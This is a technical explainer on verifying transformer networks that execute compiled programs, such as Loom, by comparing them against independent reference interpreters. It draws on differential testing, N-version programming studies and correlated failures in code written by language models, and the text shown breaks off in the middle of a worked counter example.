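# Checking a neural network against an independent interpreter: reference oracles and agreement between execution paths

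## Neural networks that execute programs, and the interpreter that checks them

A neural network performs a fixed series of arithmetic steps. It multiplies its input numbers by stored constants called weights, adds the products, applies a simple function, and repeats this many times to produce its output numbers. Nearly all networks in use get their weights from training on data. In a small family of networks, a designer instead works out the weights from a specification, and the network runs programs one instruction after another, as a processor does. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program that reads instructions and carries them out directly, can run the same programs. Comparing its results with the network's is an easy way to look for errors in the network. The method also applies to networks that learned a computation from examples, and to large trained models that engineers move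 from one piece of software to another.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a computer built inside a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A compiler translates a C program into a list of much simpler instructions, and the transformer executes one instruction per forward pass, which is a single run through its eight layers. The output of each pass becomes the input of the next until the program halts. Turkcan has run a sorting routine, a playable game of Snake and a Sudoku solver this way.

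### One instruction, layer by layer

An instruction set is the list of operations a machine can perform, with the exact effect of each. Loom has 22 operations, including addition, bitwise logic, jumps, and reading or writing memory through a pointer. An opcode is the code that identifies an operation. A program counter holds the address of the next instruction to execute.

Each Loom instruction consists of three addresses, a, b and c. The oldest of the 22 operations is SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program counter jumps to c; otherwise it advances by one. Given enough memory, this operation alone can express any computation. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) had already put a transformer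 in a loop and fed it instructions and memory together, and the released version used ten layers for SUBLEQ alone. Turkcan's other 21 operations make programs shorter. One of them, a write through a pointer, cut the Sudoku solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

A transformer is a stack of layers with the same structure. The blog Made of Bugs describes each layer as an update that takes the current state, one column of numbers per position, and produces the next state. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. Attention scores how well each column matches the others and copies information into it from the best matches. The feedforward part then works on each column separately, using a function called ReLU that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Half of Loom's layers use only the feedforward part.

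In its default size, Loom's whole state is a table of 155 rows and 1,024 columns. The first 32 columns are scratch space, the next 64 hold data, and the remaining 928 hold instructions. Because the program is stored in the table, the weights stay the same whatever program runs.

Loom writes each binary digit as −1 or +1 instead of 0 or 1, so the eight-bit number 5, 00000101, becomes −1 −1 −1 −1 −1 +1 −1 +1. This makes addresses easy to look up. Loom compares two ten-bit addresses by multiplying them digit by digit and adding the products, so identical addresses score 10 and addresses that differ in one bit score 8. It then multiplies each score by ten, and attention gives each column a share proportional to the exponential of the result. A column whose address is off by one bit therefore gets a share about 485 million times smaller than the right one. The signs also work as switches, because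 ReLU passes +1 and blocks −1.

Suppose the program counter is 200 and column 200 holds the addresses 40, 41 and 230. Column 40 contains 5 and column 41 contains 3. The instruction should compute 3 − 5, store −2 in column 41 and, because −2 is negative, jump to 230.

Layer 1 fetches the three addresses in column 200 and copies them into scratch space. Each column is labeled with its own address, and attention finds column 200 by comparing the program counter with these labels. The scratch column, which holds the counter, matches it just as well as column 200 does, so the copy arrives at about half strength, and the feedforward part scales it back up.

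Layer 2 uses the same address matching to read the operands from columns 40 and 41. It also decodes the operation. A first address below 32 would select one of the other 21 operations, but here it is 40, so the instruction is SUBLEQ. The layer then sets up the subtraction 3 − 5. Turkcan keeps the design compact by turning every operation into a subtraction at this stage. To add, layer 2 first flips the sign of one operand, and to move a number, it subtracts zero from it. Layer 3 handles the pointer operations and also rounds both operands to exact values of −1 and +1.

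Layer 4 subtracts, working out all eight result bits at once. Take the bit with place value P (1, 2, 4 and so on), and let D be the difference between the two numbers when one keeps only that bit and the bits below it. The result, again as −1 or +1, is

r = 2([D ≥ −P] + [D ≤ −1] + [D ≥ P]) − 3,

where each bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Two ReLU units suffice for a bracket, because ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) equals 1 for every whole number t from zero upward and 0 for every whole number below. For 3 − 5, the lowest bit has D = 1 − 1 = 0, which gives −1, a binary 0. At P = 2, D = 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a binary 1. From P = 4 upward D stays at −2, and each of those bits is 1. The result is 11111110, which is −2 in the usual signed notation. Turkcan proves the formula for every pair of inputs whose digits are exactly −1 or +1, and the proof explains why layer 3 has to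 round first: with digits slightly off, D is no longer a whole number and the brackets blur.

Layer 5 writes −2 into column 41. Layer 6 computes the next address in sequence, 201, and a flag for whether to branch, and layer 7 uses the flag to select 230. Layer 8 rounds any digit in memory or in the program counter that has drifted by up to 0.1 back to exactly −1 or +1. The next pass starts at column 230. A halt instruction sets the counter to zero, and the loop stops.

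### The same program without the network

A direct interpreter for Loom's instruction set is a loop that looks up the instruction at the program counter and executes it. For SUBLEQ, it subtracts the number at a from the number at b, stores the result at b, and sets the counter to c if the result is zero or less. Otherwise, it adds one to the counter. The lookup and the SUBLEQ case take about three lines of ordinary code, and the other 21 operations have similar cases. The interpreter uses no attention, no ReLU and no digits of −1 and +1.

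Turkcan wrote such an interpreter and uses it to check the transformer. Both start from the same compiled instructions and provide separate execution paths, or complete ways of getting from a program's input to its result. Visitors to the web page *Loom Sudoku* can run the solver on either path. Turkcan reports identical results on every program tested, in a suite of 111 tests. The paths also match step by step. In the *Loom C Debugger*, each step is one forward pass and one instruction, so each state of the network has a counterpart in the interpreter.

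The published description of Loom includes a case where comparing the network with an independent interpreter could reveal a disagreement. An instruction is defined as SUBLEQ when its first address is 32 or more, but the network, as Turkcan describes it, checks only the bit worth 32. The two rules agree for addresses 32 to 63. Data memory in the default size runs from column 32 to column 95, however, and that bit is off in the numbers 64 to 95. An interpreter built from the definition would therefore recognise an instruction with first address 70 as SUBLEQ, while a network built from the description would not. The released code may handle this case differently, or the compiler may never produce such an instruction. Only a test with a first address from 64 to 95 would show whether the released network departs from the definition in this way.

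### The oracle problem

A software test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), call the latter a test oracle, meaning a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. They trace the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is that many programs have no such procedure other than a person working out the answer by hand. Generating test inputs automatically does not help much if a person must then judge each output.

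Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function that takes a tester's actions and the system's responses and returns true or false, though it may return no result for some cases. They compare it with a hypothetical perfect oracle, the ground truth. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no practical oracle is both.

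Some programs are written because nobody knows the answer in advance. To test these, Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle in 1981, a second version of the program produced independently, perhaps by another team or in another programming language. The tester runs both versions on the same input and accepts the output if they agree. In the terms of the later survey, this oracle is unsound only when both versions give the same wrong answer. Its reliability therefore depends on how often the two are wrong together, and on their independence, which is hard to ensure.

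*An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, recommends generating random sequences of operations, feeding them to both the program and a simulation of it, and comparing the behaviour. The tester must also be able to repeat a sequence exactly, to locate a bug by binary search. According to the report, building the test set-up always took much less time than designing and writing the program.

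*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) gave differential testing its lasting name and described its use on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. McKeeman's generator wrote random C programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of arbitrary characters to programs that compiled, ran and resembled real ones. Several compilers processed each program. If the results all matched, the system discarded the test; if one differed, a person examined it. Computer time cost far less than expert judgement, so it made sense to run millions of tests and examine only the disagreements. These tests often exposed bugs that people would be unlikely to think of testing for, such as a compiler's failure to read a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros.

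McKeeman also found disagreements in which neither compiler was wrong, because the C standard leaves some constructs undefined and compilers may treat them differently. Loom also leaves a case undefined. Its FIND operation searches memory for a value and returns its position, provided the value occurs exactly once. If the value occurs twice, the network's attention splits between the two places and returns an average of their addresses, which may match neither. An interpreter written as a plain loop might return the first match. Since the instruction set specifies no result for this case, the disagreement indicates an error in the program, or in the compiler that allowed it, rather than in the network's arithmetic.

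McKeeman compared compilers without treating any one as the standard, so a difference could in principle be the fault of any of them. Loom is checked against a reference implementation, a separate interpreter whose output the tester takes as the standard. The interpreter can serve this role because it is simple. A reader can compare its three lines of code with the definition of SUBLEQ in a minute, but cannot do the same with Loom's several million weights, even if 99.9% of them are zero.

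### Why run the network at all

If the interpreter is simpler and easier to trust, it seems odd to run anything else. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) raises this puzzle for testing in general. Comparing a program with an oracle makes sense only if the oracle is more likely to be right, which usually means it is simpler, but then one could use the oracle and drop the program. The essay lists some exceptions, such as when the oracle is too slow or covers only part of the inputs.

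Loom is slow. One forward pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a fast consumer graphics card, and the first-person game among Turkcan's demonstrations needs around 500 instructions per tick, so each tick takes about five seconds. Turkcan also built a leaner engine that multiplies only the 8,000 or so non-zero weights, but the interpreter is still faster for interactive programs, and it runs the enemies in one version of the game Doom on Turkcan's project page. A transformer is a poor choice for someone who only wants the output of a C program. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) study small networks whose weights a language model writes from a plain-language description, and they concede that a program is simpler for a rule that stands alone.

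Bhattacharjee and colleagues name three settings in which it is useful to have the computation in the form of a network. A hardware accelerator may be able to run only networks. A model may mix learned parts with parts that must be exact. Researchers who develop tools for explaining what networks do need test networks whose inner workings they already know, so they can check the tools' answers.

The most ambitious plans are for the mixed model. Turkcan suggests building traffic rules or safety limits directly into the layers of a network that interprets camera images, so that enforcing them would not depend on anything learned. This is only a proposal, and Loom itself runs alone. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes systems that have gone further. One, Qwenputer, adds layers that act as a 32-bit processor to the language model Qwen3.5-4B. A successor, QwenPU, runs a tiny story-writing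 model as a C program on such a processor, which takes roughly 25,000 steps of the host model per character of the story. Chawla and Dhiman's own system compiles a different small story-writing model directly into the host's layers and takes one step per character.

They argue for embedding the component because it then travels inside the host's file and needs no separate service, but they acknowledge that a separate small model can also run on the same machine. The combined file takes 18.1 gigabytes, while the host's own 0.8 billion weights would take less than two gigabytes at two bytes each. So far, the case for embedding depends mostly on what exact components inside learned models might later make possible.

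This makes testing easier, because a reference interpreter is available from the start. People build these networks for reasons other than getting the program's output. Ordinary software rarely has a reference that is simple, trustworthy and fast, because anyone who had one would ship that instead.

### Where the weights come from

How much a comparison can reveal depends on where the weights came from. Loom's weights are compiled, which means they are calculated from a specification without training. The designer knows what every layer should do, and the interpreter follows the same specification, so any disagreement within the rules is a mistake in either the network or the interpreter. For example, one of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined computes the day of the week for a given date. The language model that wrote it used a 4 instead of a 5, which made every answer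 wrong by one day. Comparing the network's answer with that of ordinary calendar code for any single date reveals such an error.

When a network's weights are learned from data, there may still be an exact rule for the right answer, but nobody has designed how the network computes it. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) covers nine small tasks of this kind, using transformers built so that researchers can extract what they learned as readable Python code. One task is to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. Ordinary code does this perfectly, which makes it a natural reference. One trained program labelled every list in its sampled test set correctly, but the study found inputs on which programs with perfect sampled scores fail. Learned networks can make errors on unusual inputs that no specification would lead a tester to try.

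In Chawla and Dhiman's story-writer, training set the weights and a compiler then placed them in the host. Their reference is a version of the trained story-writer that uses integer arithmetic, and the compiled model produced the same characters in the runs they tested. This comparison checks the compiler's work but doesn't measure the quality of the stories.

An ordinary trained model, such as a chatbot, has no reference of this sort because no one can write down the instructions it should follow. Engineers can still run the same weights on two engines, the software or hardware that performs a network's arithmetic, and compare the results. Different engines may add numbers in a different order or keep fewer digits, so engineers must set a tolerance, the largest numerical difference that still counts as agreement. This comparison can miss errors in the weights themselves. Loom's transformer,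 for example, runs on a standard engine in the browser, on the leaner engine for non-zero weights and on a programmable chip. If Turkcan had set one weight wrongly, all three could have produced the same wrong result, and exposing it would have required the interpreter, which uses no weights.

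## Choosing a reference and keeping it independent

Comparing a network with an interpreter can reveal a wrong weight, but not a mistake in anything the two share. The choice of reference therefore determines which mistakes the comparison can't detect.

### Candidates for the reference

A direct interpreter like Loom's is usually the obvious choice. It is short, and a tester can compare it with the network step by step. But someone has to write it, and that is often the same person who built the network.

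In March 2026, Christos Tzamos and others presented another transformer computer in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, a post on *Field Notes*, the blog of the AI company Percepta. It runs C programs compiled to WebAssembly, a standard instruction set that web browsers execute. According to Turkcan, the network has seven layers and contains a WebAssembly interpreter. It reads the program as input text and writes out a growing record of the execution, whereas Loom repeatedly overwrites a fixed-size table.

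Percepta has released transformer-vm, code for compiling programs into weights. It first describes the computation as a graph, where each node is one exact operation and the links show which results feed into which nodes. It then calculates the weights from the graph. *mlx-transformer-vm*, a port to Apple's MLX library, lists which of its files correspond to Percepta's. The list shows that the original includes two possible references, an exact evaluator that runs the graph in ordinary code and a WebAssembly interpreter.

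Having both helps to locate a mistake. If the evaluator and a trusted interpreter disagree, the graph is wrong. If they agree but the network gives a different result, the mistake arose in turning the graph into weights, or from rounding when the network ran. The evaluator alone would miss an error in the graph, because the network is built from the same graph. An evaluator is also useful before the network exists. The port has no weights or transformer yet, but its developer can already compare it with Percepta's original on small programs such as an addition and a Fibonacci calculation.

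Some compilers start from a source program that a tester can evaluate directly. Turkcan lists two, Tracr and ALTA. Tracr turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, and ALTA extends RASP with loops. RASP's operations correspond to things a transformer layer can do, such as selecting positions in a text and averaging values from them. A RASP program might compute, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For the input x, a, x, the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. A tester can evaluate the RASP program in ordinary code and compare the answers with the compiled transformer's output. This also tests the compiler, because the reference doesn't use the compiler's output, but it can't show that the RASP program does what its writer intended.

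WebAssembly also has reference interpreters that were written without transformers in mind. The maintainers of the standard publish an official one in OCaml and keep its code close to the standard's text. It has very little in common with a network like Percepta's beyond the standard itself. The developers of Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly, stopped testing against the official interpreter because it is slow. They switched to WasmRef-Isabelle, published in 2023 by Conrad Watt and colleagues, who used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that it follows a formal version of the standard. It is fast enough for large numbers of random tests. Some doubt remains about whether the formal version matches the standard that people read.

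Loom has no outside reference, because Turkcan devised its instruction set. A designer who picks an existing instruction set can use well-tested references that already exist, but may have to build a bigger machine, since WebAssembly, for example, has roughly 200 operations to Loom's 22.

### What two paths share

A network and its reference can share parts even when their code looks nothing alike. The table lists each kind of sharing with an example of a mistake it would hide.

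| Shared part | A mistake that both paths would repeat |
|---|---|
| Specification | The definition of a jump has "zero or less" where the designer meant "less than zero" |
| Compiler | A minus sign gets lost on the way from C to instructions |
| Input encoding | A common loader puts every constant one memory slot too late |
| Expected answers | The tester copied the expected result from an earlier run that was wrong |
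| Author | One person believes that shifting −4 right by one bit gives 126, although the definition gives −2 |
| Coding assistant | One AI model misreads an operation and writes the misreading into both programs |

Turkcan calls Loom's interpreter an "independent verification oracle". It is independent of the network's weights, but the interpreter and the network both run the output of the same compiler, so comparing them cannot reveal a compiler error. Loom has no instruction that multiplies two numbers, only an operation that performs a single step of binary multiplication. Repeating that operation gives the right product as long as the multiplier is not negative. For signed numbers, the compiler has to add instructions that work out the sign, multiply the absolute values and negate the result if necessary. If the compiler left out the negation, for example, the network and the interpreter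 would both execute every instruction correctly and return 15 for −3 × 5.

The compiler exists in both Python and JavaScript. Comparing the two versions could reveal a mistake in one of them, but not a wrong rule that Turkcan carried over from one to the other. Loom's test suite includes 50 compiled C programs, such as one that finds greatest common divisors. If the tester works out the expected answers mathematically, these tests can catch compiler errors that comparing execution paths would miss, though only for the programs and inputs in the suite.

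Input encoding is less of a concern for Loom because only the network needs its numbers converted to −1s and +1s. If the conversion reversed the order of the bits, only the network would go wrong, and the comparison would show the error. An interpreter that read its program out of the network's table would lose this advantage.

A newer concern is that the same coding assistant may write both the network and its reference. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, by @austegard.com, describes how an AI assistant, working from Percepta's announcement, built a transformer with 12 operations and 964 compiled weights in a day and a half. Its output was identical to a reference interpreter's on every test program. Because the assistant also produced the entire validation, the match is good evidence that the weights implement the operations as the assistant understood them, but weak evidence that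 it understood them correctly. For example, the ROT operation rotates the top three values on a stack, and a rotation can go in either direction. An assistant that had the direction wrong would probably make the same mistake in both programs, and their outputs would still match.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

People who never speak to each other can also make the same mistake. This is a problem for N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. Some advocates recommended it for testing too, with one version serving as a pseudo-oracle for another. Both uses assume that separately written versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version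 Programming* (1986).

Students wrote 27 programs in Pascal from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a given circle, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, because a shared set might have removed the same mistakes from every program.

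All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a 28th version, which Knight and Leveson called the gold program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. Programs written far apart also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them.

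Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero between them but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and they did not think the specification caused any of these shared faults.

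Algirdas Avizienis, who helped introduce N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They objected that the student programmers had followed no strict development process and had tested too little. They also cited a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

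In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the Los Angeles experiments, though they allowed that the inputs there may have been harder. The later Los Angeles study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson added that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

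Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Their critics gave reasons why a stricter process might reduce joint failures, but no measurements showing that it did. The 1986 result covers only one small, geometry-heavy program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it applied more widely.

### Why separate programs fail together

In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee showed mathematically why joint failures should be expected even from programmers working in complete isolation. They considered all the programs that competent people might write for a specification and defined q(x) as the share that fail on input x. For most inputs q(x) is near zero, but for a few tricky ones it is higher. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[q], the average of q(x) over all inputs.

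Now pick two programs separately. On a particular input x, both fail with probability q(x) × q(x), because neither programmer influenced the other. Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q).

The last step uses only the definition of variance, Var(q) = E[q²] − E[q]². If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be E[q]². The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so separate programs then fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

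Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, that a program fails on each of these with probability q(x) = 0.1, and that neither program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 0.001², or one in a million. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, which is 100 times as many.

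Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average pair of their 27 programs failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, compared with about 0.4 if the failures had been independent. When one program failed, a second chosen at random also failed about 1.8% of the time, so comparing the two would still have exposed about 98% of the first program's failures. But this is an average, and a tester has only one pair. Comparing the Virginia program that failed 323 times with its partner from Irvine might have exposed none of those failures.

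Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs that people produce by different methods. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances of failure under the two methods, then

P(both fail) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and can be zero or negative if different inputs are hard for each. This is a good reason to check a network against an interpreter rather than another network. Loom can go wrong when two attention scores tie or when a digit drifts away from −1 or +1, and neither can happen in an interpreter written as a plain loop. But a vague definition can cause errors in both Loom and the interpreter.

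When two implementations fail on the same input, comparing them misses the failure only if their wrong answers match. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, made this point about voting systems, and Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority answer has also failed. Their reply is fair for an aircraft, but a tester benefits from any disagreement, even between two wrong answers.

Two programs with unrelated mistakes are less likely to agree by accident when the output has more possible values. If both get a yes-or-no result wrong, they must agree because there is only one wrong value, whereas an eight-bit number has 255 wrong values and unrelated mistakes will seldom produce the same one. Comparing the whole state after every step makes an accidental match less likely still. These comparisons don't help when both authors made the same mistake, because their programs will then usually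 produce the same wrong answer.

### Programs and answers from language models

A second version of a program used to cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun to experiment with them. Anyone testing a network can now easily have an AI model write the interpreter, so it matters how often AI-written programs fail on the same inputs.

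In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of the 48 never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about three expected.

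Most of these failures came from one misunderstanding. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three instead. If the points lie nearly in a line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest circle around them, which only has to span the outer two. Using a different programming language did not prevent the mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

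Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 when they took the majority answer of three. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making programs differ. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. In about 66% of pairs of faulty programs, both failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share rose to about 72%.

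They also measured how much a majority vote of five programs improves reliability, as a share of the improvement it would bring if the programs failed independently. The share was 24% when one model wrote all five programs and 44% when different models wrote them. Changing the language had a smaller effect, raising the share from 37% to 44%, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. No pairing of models was more reliable than the best single model. The models tested are now well behind the frontier. The stronger ones failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, but repeated attempts by the same model still tended to fail together.

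Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which hides joint failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they were accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These figures probably overstate how often two faulty interpreters would match, because they come from answers to questions rather than programs, and a multiple-choice question leaves few ways to be wrong.

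It may seem that a tester should simply look for the reference whose errors correlate least with the network's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that this depends on how often the two fail. They studied pairs of models judging whether claims are true, and split the chance that both accept a false claim into two parts. If each model errs with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

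p² + ρp(1 − p).

When the models' verdicts were read from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. For models that err this often, accuracy matters about as much as correlation.

The second part of the formula matters more when programs rarely fail. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the first part is 0.09 and the second is 0.021. With p = 0.001 and the same ρ, the first part is 0.000001 and the second is about 0.0001, as in the example with the tricky inputs. A tester with a poor interpreter should first make it more accurate, but once both paths are nearly always right, almost all the remaining joint failures come from what the paths share.

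### Testing the reference and settling disagreements

A reference can contain mistakes, so it needs its own tests. The gold program of 1986 had a longer history than the 27 programs checked against it. Researchers had written it in Fortran for an earlier experiment and run it on several million test cases. After the program was translated into Pascal, the Virginia team also inspected its code in detail. Knight and Leveson admitted that all 28 programs might still share an unnoticed fault.

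Ron and colleagues wrote a new reference in Python and checked it with 82 small tests aimed at the known boundary cases of the 15 conditions. Nogueira and colleagues took their expected answers from human-written solutions. They ran their tests on three of these solutions per problem and measured how much of the code the tests exercised. They also planted small mistakes in the code, and the tests caught 86% of them on average.

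For a small instruction set, a tester can also work out expected results by hand. The definition of SUBLEQ has three cases that matter for the jump: a result below zero, exactly zero and above zero. Calculating one example of each takes a few minutes and doesn't involve the network, the compiler or the interpreter's code.

When the reference and the network disagree, either may be wrong, or neither. Ron and colleagues found a disagreement in which neither side was wrong. The missile specification leaves open whether a program should compare an angle with a threshold just below 180 degrees or compare the angle on the other side with a threshold just above 180 degrees. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different results under the rounded comparison that the specification requires. The reference used the first method, so programs that used the second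 were counted as failing.

A third implementation can help. If two of the three agree, the tester can check the third for errors first. This works only if the two that agree are separate from each other. Loom's two software engines run the same weights, so if one weight were wrong, both would give the same wrong result, and the correct interpreter would appear to be at fault. A better third path would be a second interpreter that someone else writes from Turkcan's definitions. Even then, agreement between two implementations only suggests where to look first. The tester must use the definition to determine which result is wrong, and if it does not cover the case, the tester has found a gap in the definition.

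### Reducing what the paths share

The specification is the hardest thing to avoid sharing, so it is worth improving before anyone writes code. Knight and Leveson rewrote theirs after an earlier experiment had revealed ambiguities. During the work, they answered the students' questions by email, and when a question exposed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. For an instruction set, the specification should at least cover overflow, invalid pointers, and what happens when a search finds no match or two matches.

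Ideally, someone other than the network's designer writes the interpreter from the definition, without reading the network's code. If an AI assistant built the network, a different model should write the interpreter, seeing only the definition. Measurements by Nogueira and colleagues suggest that using a different model will help somewhat, but that rewording the request to the same model will not.

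A tester can check a compiler like Loom's by compiling the same source program with an ordinary C compiler instead, running it on an ordinary processor, and comparing the final results. These can differ even when Loom's compiler is correct, because the two versions may use integers of different widths. Ordinary C calculates with wider integers, so 100 + 100 is 200, but in Loom's eight-bit arithmetic it is −56. To avoid such mismatches, the tester has to cut every intermediate result to eight bits or restrict the inputs so that nothing overflows.

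Some results can be checked without a reference. A solved Sudoku is correct if every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and the original clues are unchanged. This check shares only the rules of Sudoku with the solver, so it can expose a wrong grid even if the mistake came from the compiler or from the author misunderstanding what an instruction does. It doesn't show where the mistake is, and comparing the two execution paths step by step is better for finding it.

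The interpreter can also lose its independence after it is finished. If the two paths disagree and the tester edits the interpreter until they match, the tester may copy an error from the network into the reference. To prevent this, the tester can change the interpreter only when they can point to the line in the definition that requires the change.

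## Running both paths and comparing their states

Once the interpreter has passed its own tests, the tester can run it alongside the network. In a lockstep comparison, both paths start from the same program and memory and execute one instruction. The tester then converts the network's state into ordinary integers and compares it with the interpreter's. If the states match, both paths execute the next instruction. If they differ, the run stops, and the tester knows which instruction to examine.

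### Loading and decoding

The tester compiles the program once and loads the result into both paths. The interpreter can hold the instructions as a list and the data memory as 64 integers. For the network, the tester writes the same numbers into Loom's table as digits of −1 and +1. In Turkcan's layout for the default table, which counts rows and columns from zero, an instruction fills rows 0 to 29 of its column, a data value fills rows 30 to 37, and the program counter fills rows 84 to 93 of column 0. The program has to match the size of the table because instructions start at column 96 in the default version but at column 192 in the 512-column version, which has more data memory.

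After each forward pass, the tester decodes the digits. For a data value, the tester reads eight digits from the most significant down, replaces each −1 with 0, and adds up the place values, where the top digit's place value is −128. For example, the digits −1 −1 −1 −1 −1 +1 −1 +1 become 5.

Decoding is simple but easy to get wrong, because bit order can differ even within one project. *threshold-computers*, a collection of processors built from neurons that output only 0 or 1, stores its state with the most significant bit first but numbers the inputs of its adders from the least significant bit. A decoder that read Loom's 5 backwards would return −96. The numbers 0 and −1 have the same bits in either order, so a test of only those two would not reveal the mistake.

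Loom also uses the same eight digits for numbers and pointers, so 10010110 can mean either −106 or memory slot 150, which exists in the 512-column version. If an interpreter written in Python used −106 as a position in a list of 160 slots, it would return slot 54 without warning, because Python counts negative positions from the end. Pointers also count from the start of data memory, while the addresses inside instructions are column numbers, so slot 5 and column 37 are the same place.

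Comparing the states before the first instruction exposes many of these mistakes, since the network has not yet calculated anything. But it can miss errors that cancel out, such as when the loader and the decoder both reverse the bits. These errors show up at the first increment. If the loader stores 5 as −96, the network increments it to −95, which the decoder reads as −123 instead of 6.

The interpreter has counterparts for the 64 data values and the program counter. Most of the remaining table, including the instructions and the column addresses, should never change, so the tester can compare it with a copy saved at the start. This check matters because layer 8 corrects only data memory and the program counter, so any error introduced into an instruction would remain.

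### A counter that never reaches 9

Suppose column 32 holds 5, column 33 holds 9 and column 34 holds 0. The following program adds one to column 32 until it equals column 33.

| Column | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | INC 32 | Add 1 to column 32 |
| 97 | MOV 34, 32 | Copy column 32 into column 34 |
| 98 | SUB 34, 33 | Subtract column 33 from column 34 |
| 99 | JNZ 34, 96 | Jump to column 96 if column 34 is not zero |
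| 100 | HALT | Stop |

A correct run takes four rounds of the loop and then halts, 17 instructions in all. Suppose the designer mistakenly used the condition D > −8 instead of D ≥ −8 in layer 4's subtraction formula for bit 3, the bit with place value 8.

Loom adds one by subtracting −1, whose lowest four bits are 1111, or 15. For bit 3, subtracting −1 from 5 gives D = 5 − 15 = −10, and subtracting it from 6 gives D = −9. Both versions of the condition are false for these values, so the results are correct. For 7, D is exactly −8. The correct formula gives 2(1 + 1 + 0) − 3 = +1, which sets bit 3 and makes the result 8. The faulty one gives 2(0 + 1 + 0) − 3 = −1, so the carry into bit 3 is lost and 7 becomes 0.

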